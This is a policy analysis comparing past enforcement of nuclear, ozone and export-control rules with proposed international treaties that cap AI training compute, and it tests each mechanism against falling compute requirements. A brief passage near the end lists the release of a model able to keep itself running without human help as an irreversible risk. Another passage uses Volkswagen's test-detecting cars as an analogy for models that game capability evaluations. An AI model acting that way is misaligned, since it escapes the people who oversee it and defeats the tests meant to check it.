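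On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, after the IAEA (2025) concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at three sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States joined the bombing nine days later.

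UN sanctions on Iran returned only after the bombing. Under the snapback mechanism in the Security Council resolution behind the JCPOA, any member of the deal could report a serious breach, and sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so none could block the sanctions on its own. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members said it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany held back for years, hoping to revive the agreement, and triggered snapback on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism expired. Sanctions returned a month later, more than six years after Iran first exceeded the stockpile cap.

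### What inspectors can no longer see

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 strikes. In September it agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but abandoned that agreement after the sanctions returned. Its nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on February 28, 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

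By November 2026 inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only Iranian facility they had visited in the previous quarter was the Bushehr power plant. They could not account for the 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, believes much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

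Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Its ambassador to the UN nuclear agency argues that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Grossi replies that Iran is legally obliged to grant access. He is right, since Iran's basic safeguards agreement remains in force, but Iran is also right that inspectors were visiting its enrichment plants until two days before the bombing.

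### Did the limits fail?

Defenders of the JCPOA say it worked until the United States left. The inspection record supports them, and Iran held back for a year after the withdrawal, which makes it hard to argue that it was only waiting for an excuse. If both sides had kept to the agreement, Iran would have had at most 203 kg of low-enriched uranium in June 2025 and a breakout time of about a year.

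Critics answer, correctly, that the deal only delayed the problem. Its cap on centrifuges would have begun to loosen in January 2026, and Iran kept its engineers and thousands of stored machines. Iran went from full compliance to 60% enrichment in under two years. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about twelve days. But delay was the negotiators' aim, so the criticism is stronger as a warning that countries keep to a limit only as long as they have reasons to.

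Supporters of the strikes can point out that bombing did what inspections had not, destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be working. But it also made the remaining danger much harder to measure. Turning 42 kg of Iran's 60% uranium into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb takes about 125 separative work units (SWU). A hidden workshop with 175 advanced centrifuges, each producing 5 SWU a year, could do that in just over seven weeks. That is less than 1% of the more than 20,000 centrifuges Iran had installed before the strikes, and since 2021 nobody outside the country has known how many others it has made.

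The strikes probably set back Iran's ability to make material for many bombs, but nobody can say with confidence how much they delayed its ability to make a first bomb.

### Russia's missed deadline

The Montreal Protocol has a gentler procedure, which its members use routinely, including against France, Greece and the European Union. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) describes how it works. A country can report its own difficulties, or another member or the treaty's secretariat can raise them. A committee of ten countries examines the case and recommends to the annual meeting of all members how to respond. The responses escalate from help with money, data and technology to a formal caution, and finally to suspension of treaty rights, including the right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

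The first of these responses is credible because it is funded. In 1990 member countries created the Multilateral Fund, with initial contributions of $240 million, to pay for developing countries' switch to other chemicals. It has since received more than $4 billion. The treaty also bans members from trading controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that left would lose that trade.

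Russia tested the Montreal Protocol's compliance system in the 1990s. It had inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry, and as a developed country it had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by January 1, 1996. It met its earlier limits only because its economy had collapsed. In October 1994 it warned other members that it would probably miss the deadline, and it later asked for up to five more years. The committee treated a joint statement by Russia and its neighbors as a self-report, although Russia had not labeled it as one.

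In December 1995 the Montreal Protocol's members refused to change the deadline. They let Russia keep exporting to former Soviet republics on condition that nobody there resold the chemicals, and they recommended financial help for Russia. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* required annual progress reports and made the aid depend on satisfactory answers to the committee's questions. Russia objected to the trade restrictions and demanded a vote. The chair recorded the objection but declared the decision adopted by consensus, a practice Werksman calls "consensus minus one".

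Russia was too rich to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, to which it owed more than $54 million. Instead, ten governments pledged $19 million in October 1998 to close its CFC factories, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*. The companies received compensation only after the closures had been confirmed, and the World Bank would keep checking the sites for five years, edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports.

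Russia consumed 13,955 weighted tons in 1996, when its limit was zero. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* allowed Russia to remain a member in good standing as long as it kept to a new schedule, under threat of having its trade cut off. Russia also missed the new targets for 1999 and 2000, but the Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* records that Russia closed CFC production on December 20, 2000.

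Donors paid $29 million to close seven companies with a combined capacity of about 140,000 tons a year, or 21 cents per kilogram of annual capacity. Much of that capacity was idle. Russia made 16,770 tons of CFCs in 1996, and the donors paid about $1.70 per kilogram of that output, which is still cheap.

In practice Russia got the five years it had asked for, and some of its CFCs reached the black market. Formally refusing the extension still mattered, because it kept Russia in breach and required it to report to the committee every year. The case shows how to handle a country that wants to comply but cannot afford to. Werksman stresses that Russia never rejected the treaty's aims. Iran after 2019 could have complied and chose not to, so more technical assistance would not have helped.

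### Fines and bans for exporters

The disk-drive maker Seagate received the largest penalty under American export rules for sales to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Between August 2020 and September 2021, Seagate sold Huawei 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without the required license. Its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, so Seagate became the sole supplier. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million over five years.

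The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the fine was more than twice the profit it estimated Seagate had made. A fine deters a company only if it exceeds the profit divided by the chance of being caught. If officials catch one violation in four, the rate Epoch AI assumed for chip smuggling, a fine of twice the profit costs a violator only half the profit on average. The fine would have to be more than four times the profit to make cheating unprofitable on average. Seagate's sales were easy to notice, so its fine may have been adequate, but a fine of twice the profit would be too low for a company that hid its sales well.

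The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, shows the force of a stronger penalty. From 2010 to 2016, ZTE sent about $32 million of American goods to Iran as part of contracts worth hundreds of millions. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $892 million. The BIS then found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and in April 2018 it banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. Because ZTE depended on American chips, it stopped its main operations within a month.

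The ban was so effective that it became a diplomatic problem. President Trump said it was costing too many Chinese jobs, and in July the government lifted it in return for another $1 billion, $400 million in escrow and ten years of outside monitoring. An AI developer that rents its chips would be just as vulnerable to losing its supplier, while one that owns them could keep operating for years but would fall behind.

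### Speed, cost and monitoring

| Case | Time to the main response | Main cost | Monitoring afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Six years from the first overrun to UN sanctions | Sanctions and two wars | Inspectors lost access to the enrichment plants |
| Russia | Talks began before the breach; production ended five years after the deadline | About $29 million in aid | Annual reports continued, with site checks after closure |
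| Seagate | Two years and eight months from the first sales | $300 million fine | Audits |
| ZTE | Seven years from the first shipments | $1.9 billion in penalties, and a shutdown | Outside monitors for ten years |

None of these responses was fast enough for AI, where a large data center can finish a forbidden training run in days. Monitoring survived when the violator still had something to gain by cooperating. Russia wanted aid and export markets, and ZTE needed chips. Iran had lost most of the deal's economic benefits in 2018, so cutting inspections became one of its few ways to pressure the other side. The IAEA put the cost of inspections under the JCPOA and the Additional Protocol together at only €10.4 million a year, by its own estimate.

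### The MIRI draft's ladder of responses

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets much shorter deadlines. A government that suspects a violation can demand an explanation, and the accused government must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, for an inspection. The accused government must open the site within 24 hours. After finding a violation, the Council can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers.

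Even if the Council decided instantly, the deadlines would allow six days to pass, five for an answer and one for access. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100s running at half of peak performance could complete about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 26 times the draft's ceiling. Any site with more than about 3,900 H100s could reach the ceiling before inspectors arrived. The deadlines are much shorter than the 24 days in the JCPOA, but at a large site they would only help governments respond to a violation that had already happened. Preventing one would depend on the inspectors already stationed there.

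The draft presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so accusers need not prove what the developer intended. This avoids the kind of argument that governments had for more than twenty years about the purpose of Iran's nuclear program.

The draft's voting rule is weaker than those in earlier agreements. An inspection needs the agreement of every Council member, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centers. Under snapback, sanctions on Iran returned unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and the Montreal Protocol's members overrode Russia's objection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft could adopt that rule.

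By contrast, a government with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may use force without a prior vote, and the Council reviews the action later. Outside emergencies, the government should try sanctions first, but it could still find it legally easier to bomb a data center than to inspect it. Inspection should be the easier option, because it can show that a suspicion was mistaken.

Denying chips to countries outside the agreement is the step on the ladder with the most evidence behind it. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban gave Russia a strong reason to stay in, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks of losing American parts. Advanced chips come from even fewer suppliers than CFCs did. But denying chips works slowly against a country that already has a large stock.

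The draft treaty's list of responses to a violation doesn't include help with compliance, which is the first response under the Montreal Protocol. Some violations of an AI treaty would come from weak governments that could not find or secure every chip on their territory. Paying those governments for surrendered chips, only after inspectors confirmed the handover, would copy what worked in Russia. Sixteen H100s cost $500,000 in 2025, so $29 million would buy about 930 at that price.

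Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer virus and the 2025 strikes as precedents for Protective Actions. They acknowledge that these precedents show only that governments can take such steps, not that the steps will succeed. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months. Bombing might do more lasting damage to an AI program, since almost no country can make its own advanced chips. But it would have to come before training was finished, because a trained model would be easy to hide. Inspectors have lost track of 441 kg of Iran's uranium, and a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 fits on a single disk drive.

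The draft also requires Protective Actions to end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped. Iran's experience suggests that a bombed country may refuse to let anyone in to check. The attacking government could then declare the threat over on its own authority, or keep bombing without knowing whether the work had stopped.

Withdrawal is the hardest problem. A country may leave the MIRI agreement with twelve months' notice, but it must first remove or disable its large chip clusters, and force remains an option if it then pursues superintelligence. Those terms might restrain a middle-sized country, but the JCPOA broke down when its most powerful member left, and nobody could make the United States or China surrender its data centers. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the main draft. The United States and China could install switches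 to shut down each other's chips, or build chips that stop working without regular approval from several governments. These measures would take effect without a war or a vote, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use them in an unrelated dispute.

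## Which mechanisms would survive algorithmic progress

Better training methods would weaken some limits much faster than others. One way to compare the limits is to ask what would remain of each if the compute needed for a dangerous model fell tenfold, and then a hundredfold. Nobody knows the starting figure, so suppose it is 10^25 FLOP on the day the limits take effect, ten times the threshold for the ban in the MIRI draft treaty. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the requirement falls to 10^24 FLOP after one year and 10^23 after two. At 3× a year, those falls take about two and four years.

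The model would also become cheap to train. At $2 an hour for each H100, the run costs about $11 million at the start, $1.1 million after a tenfold fall in the compute it needs, and $110,000 after a hundredfold fall. Finishing the run in 90 days takes 2,600 chips at the start, then 260, then 26.

### Training caps, fixed and falling

Scher and colleagues compare their fixed cap with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The comparison also shows the weakness of a compute cap, because a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a better model every year, while the power of a 150-kiloton explosion does not change.

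The caps researchers have proposed differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals, four of which give a numerical cap. MIRI's is the lowest, at 10^24. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) would require a license from 10^25 and ban training only above 10^27.

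If a dangerous model needs 10^25 FLOP, the two highest caps never forbid it, and their licensing rule stops covering it as soon as methods improve at all. The 10^25 cap also stops forbidding it at that point. MIRI's cap forbids it until the compute needed has fallen tenfold. After a hundredfold fall, anyone with approval could lawfully train the model with a tenth of the permitted compute. MIRI's cap would still prevent larger runs, which would probably produce something worse, so it would still have some value for people who mainly fear superintelligence.

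The most obvious way to keep a compute cap effective as algorithms improve is to keep lowering it. The Montreal Protocol lowered its CFC limits on a published schedule, but a schedule for AI would depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have an expert panel regularly revise the cap using broad tests of capability. If a new model matched DeepSeek-R1, which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, with only 4 × 10^23, the panel could divide the cap by ten. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise. They also point to the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

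A panel can lower the cap only if it knows that algorithms have improved. The MIRI draft handles this fairly well, because inspectors would see the code and data for every declared run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and developers could use only training methods on an approved list. A sudden gain in efficiency would be hard to miss in those runs, though inspectors would learn nothing from a laboratory that stayed below 10^22 FLOP.

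The draft's voting rule is a bigger problem. The head of its technical body could lower a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. A cut that hurt one country's companies might therefore last only a month. The draft could instead adopt a rule like the snapback on Iran, so that emergency cuts would stand unless the Council voted to reverse them.

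A cap can also be lowered only so far before it becomes impractical to enforce. Keeping MIRI's original tenfold margin would mean lowering the cap to 10^23 FLOP if the compute requirement fell tenfold, and to 10^22 FLOP if it fell a hundredfold. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $11,000. A government can write that cap into law, but enforcing it would require policing thousands of university groups and small companies and finding very small collections of chips.

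### Sixteen chips outside the system

The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Like the JCPOA's cap on centrifuges, this limits how fast someone could break the rules. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. They assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their peak speed compared with 16-bit, and run at half that peak.

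That amount of computation stays the same as methods improve, but it produces a better model.

| | At the start | After a tenfold fall | After a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 16 H100s to train the dangerous model | 20 years | 2 years | 73 days |
| Compute that would match a year of their work using the original methods | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| A model trained with about that much or less | | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |

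The training would still be illegal without approval, since the cluster passes 10^22 FLOP after a week, but no inspector would be present. The rule works at first because cheating takes twenty years, and a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would remove that protection. These figures assume that new methods help a small cluster as much as a large one, which may be too pessimistic.

The draft allows for a lower limit, such as eight H100s, but that would only lengthen 73 days to 146. To restore the original twenty years after a hundredfold fall, the limit would have to be 0.16 of an H100, less than half the processing power of one RTX 4090 gaming card.

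The draft also caps the cluster's memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, which helps somewhat. The limit on peak performance alone would allow someone to keep 106 of Nvidia's H20 chips, but at 96 gigabytes each, only 13 fit under the memory cap. The memory cap is also meant to make it harder to spread a training run over many small clusters. Methods for doing that are improving, which makes any limit on a single site less useful.

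Larger hidden sites are a more immediate worry. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keeping new chips inside the monitoring system, and finding the chips outside it. They concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the required compute fell.

The estimate of the breaking point is based mainly on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs large cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. One automatic classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

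Four missed sites are weak evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge intelligence agencies may do better. But a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 2,600 H100s, so satellites could easily miss a dangerous run even without algorithmic progress. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner trying to hide a site could conceal even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. About 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

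### Controlling the chip supply

Control of chip production depends much less on the threshold. An inspector who tracks every new chip from the factory to a monitored building does the same job whether a dangerous model needs ten thousand chips or ten. A useful precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which for thirteen years allowed inspectors to stay at the gates of former missile factories, where they could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes x-ray them.

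Several proposals build on this. The MIRI draft would stop production at any AI chip factory that inspectors could not monitor, and let the Executive Council cap the number of chips made each year. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three.

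Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if training no longer needed large data centers. Production control would still work on new chips, but with less margin for error. A smuggler would initially have to divert 2,600 H100s for a 90-day run, but if the compute required fell a hundredfold, 26 would be enough, and they would fit in four ordinary servers.

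It would also do nothing about chips already sold. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock should shrink if nobody can replace it. But even if nine out of ten hidden chips failed within six years, an algorithmic efficiency gain of just 3× a year would cut the number needed for a given capability by a factor of more than 700 in that time. The surviving chips would then be far more dangerous than the original stock was.

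Chipmaking could spread to more companies and countries. Ansari warns that this may happen around the time that meters and other controls inside the chips are ready. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that a secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied. They are probably right for the next several years, and export controls on chipmaking machines can extend that period. These export controls are therefore among the most durable parts of any plan, though they do the least to reduce the immediate danger.

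### Monitoring what the chips do

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect monitoring inside known data centers to survive, because inspectors would watch every chip whatever the threshold. That is too optimistic if inspectors are looking for forbidden training runs. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP at a site with 10,000 H100s, they would have to account for more than 92% of a month's chip-hours. If algorithmic progress lowered the threshold to 10^23 FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99%, because a dangerous run would take less than 1% of the site's time and would look like one of many routine jobs.

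Inspectors' work stays manageable if they approve programs instead of searching for violations. A data center could receive permission to run a fixed list of existing models, and its chips would not run anything else. The size of the forbidden run would then hardly matter. This is much more intrusive, because companies use the same chips for scientific computing and new products, and each new program would need approval.

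Nuclear regulators have plenty of experience with permanent monitoring. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. Computing is harder to observe than uranium, however. A treaty would most need tamper-resistant counters, mathematical proofs of what a chip has trained and built-in off-switches, but Ansari rates all three as still needing research.

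The MIRI draft would require operators to switch off any hardware that inspectors cannot verify. This would work at any threshold, but it would also cut off customers who use those chips for lawful services, so governments would hesitate to order it on a suspicion.

### Triggers based on tested capabilities

A limit on what a model can do does not weaken as algorithms improve, by definition. A model that can design a dangerous virus exceeds the limit whether it took 10^25 FLOP to train or 10^23. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes this approach. It uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level.

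A draft bill by Anthropic, which Politico obtained, would block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These thresholds are amounts of harm, so someone would still have to decide which test results show that a model could cause that much.

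Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* sets the threshold at AI that could triple a developer's pace of software progress. A developer that reached it would have to pause unless it already had protective measures. Tripling the pace would turn an efficiency gain of 3× a year into one of 27× a year, so this threshold targets the models that would do most to undermine the other limits. However, evaluators would have to measure a company's research speed with and without the model, which is difficult even for the company.

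Car approval also depends on test results, and it is a discouraging precedent because Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect the test. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit AI capabilities directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained. By the time a model fails a test, somebody can already copy it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also reject capability tests as the main trigger, because testers cannot check for dangers they haven't thought of.

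Testing during training partly solves this problem. Inspectors under the MIRI draft could demand saved copies of a partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. Amodei's plan would put evaluators inside the companies, where they could do something similar. Both depend on knowing that the training is happening. Regulators can probably keep track of everyone who might build the dangerous model if a run costs $11 million, but they cannot if it costs $110,000. A capability trigger remains meaningful as methods improve, but regulators need some other mechanism to find the models that require testing.

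### Duties based on a developer's size

Regulators could instead use revenue or research spending to decide which developers to supervise. California and New York already reserve some duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, argued for going further and regulating the company as a whole, with annual spending on AI research as one possible trigger. That would cover a large company's internal experiments and its reasoning models even if each training run was small.

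*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a twelve-month threshold in its proposal for outside audits, but acknowledges that time-based thresholds have problems, which it says is partly why regulators more often use computing power, revenue or spending. Whatever the measure, it says regulators should be able to change the threshold over time, and it discusses letting technically skilled officials quickly exempt developers covered by mistake.

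Banking shows how a size limit can fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023. Supervisors had kept some powers over banks of that size but had relaxed many of the requirements.

An AI developer can stay small far more easily than a bank can. A company can spend $1.1 million on a training run without much revenue, and after a hundredfold fall in cost a few individuals could pay for it. Supporters of a size-based rule can reply that the largest companies will usually reach a new capability first, because they have the most chips and researchers, so supervising them would give early warning of what smaller developers might soon be able to do. The rule would still serve that purpose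 after a hundredfold fall, but it cannot enforce a ban on everyone.

### Limits on research

A limit on research is meant to slow the fall in required compute, whereas all the mechanisms discussed so far are meant to cope with it. If restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from 10× to 2×, the hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years instead of two.

The MIRI draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on how to train models outside monitored sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Governments would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, although they estimate that about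 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

The strongest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. This rule has always been in tension with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the principle. Nuclear weapons research also required materials that almost nobody had, while many AI researchers can test an idea on hardware their university already owns.

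*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much hardware was needed to develop 36 innovations used in the main training of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, Peter Barnett of MIRI added up the compute for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. Some papers gave too little information for both figures.

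The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s running at half their 16-bit peak could repeat them in about an hour and a half. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but testing them could still require a lot of hardware at once.

Barnett then found that even a strict cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total computation at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The MIRI draft lets people keep 16 H100s without monitoring, twice as many as the cap Barnett considered. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

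The study could underestimate or overestimate the caps' effect on algorithmic progress. It counts only the experiments in published papers, so it leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. It also leaves out secret innovations at the leading companies and everything developers do after the main training run. And an idea found on eight chips may be useful only in a training run that the cap forbids. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully, so the caps might have stopped even fewer ideas than the study suggests.

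Compute limits may affect future research more. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP, the level of the MIRI ban, in 2028. But researchers may have used more chips only because they had them.

These results support the claim by Scher and colleagues that a compute ban also needs a research ban. They also show how hard the research ban would be to enforce, because so much of the work fits on hardware that nobody monitors. A law could still discourage publication, funding and open recruitment, and most researchers would probably obey it, but it could not withdraw methods that were already public. And if AI systems come to do most of the research, inspectors will learn much less from interviewing human researchers.

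### Controlling finished models

Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control who runs it. Some companies already check their customers' identities and watch for attempts to make biological weapons. Banks do similar work to detect money laundering. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor or restrict the use of models and found that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen. But none is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards built into it.

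These controls work best while a few companies host the strongest models on their own computers. Falling compute requirements weaken that arrangement because models that need less training compute are often smaller too. If developers follow a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 10^25 FLOP has roughly 290 billion parameters and, stored as 8-bit numbers, needs four H100s. At 10^24 FLOP, it has 91 billion parameters and fits on two. At 10^23 FLOP, it has 29 billion and just fits on a high-end gaming card.

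Most people will still use a convenient hosted service, so monitoring it would catch many careless criminals. That is a good reason to require monitoring, but it will not contain a model whose weights have leaked.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett returned to the subject in August 2026 with *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which examines the broader question of whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. The paper starts from a system like the MIRI draft and lists fifteen developments that could defeat it, including smuggling, better algorithms and public dependence on AI. Barnett rates four as reversible and six as difficult to reverse.

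The remaining five are almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued algorithmic progress and new approaches that need much less training compute. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can keep itself running without human help. By contrast, governments could fix a failure of chip monitoring or overcome a refusal to accept inspections.

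Creating a dangerous model is on the list even if its developer keeps it private. Training a large model already produces many copies on different chips, and the weights of the biggest open models take up only about a terabyte. A government could delete every copy it had and still be unable to prove this to a rival. Barnett writes that training may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run the trained model. Controlling use would therefore mean monitoring even very small clusters, which is why the analysis focuses so heavily on preventing training.

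Governments would have no reliable warning that they were about to lose control, so Barnett advises them to act early by tracking existing chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places and paying for better monitoring technology. Barnett also advises them to encourage small users to rent chips from large data centers instead of buying them. Barnett presents these steps as cheap ways to keep a choice open, and none of them would stop AI development.

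The ratings are one researcher's judgments, without probabilities, and Barnett works for the institute that drafted the treaty. Another problem is that the argument about missing signals would justify acting early at any date. It is more persuasive for some measures than others. A register of chips would be useful for export controls even if the fear of catastrophe proved wrong. Discouraging sales to small buyers would immediately make universities and startups somewhat less independent, for a benefit that may never be needed.

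The table applies the test to all nine mechanisms. It assumes a starting requirement of 10^25 FLOP and uses the MIRI draft's numbers for any limit that requires a specific value.

| Mechanism | After a tenfold fall, to 10^24 FLOP | After a hundredfold fall, to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training cap of 10^24 | No margin left | Allows the dangerous model, still bans larger ones |
| Cap that officials keep lowering | Works if they cut it to 10^23 in time | Needs a cut to 10^22, which covers $11,000 runs |
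| Limit of 16 unmonitored H100s | Cheating takes two years | Cheating takes 73 days |
| Control of chip production and chipmaking machines | Works on new chips, but 260 stray ones are enough for a 90-day run | Works on new chips, but 26 stray ones are enough |
| Monitoring of chip workloads | Inspectors must account for over 92% of a 10,000-chip site's month | Practical only if chips run nothing but approved programs |
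| Triggers based on tested capabilities | Still meaningful, with many more developers to test | Still meaningful, but regulators cannot find every developer |
| Duties based on size or research spending | Cover the largest companies but miss startups | Give early warning from large companies only |
| Limits on research | Can slow the next fall but not undo this one | The same, with more useful work possible on a few chips |
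| Control of finished models | Works for hosted models; a leaked copy runs on two H100s | Works for hosted models; a leaked copy runs on a gaming card |
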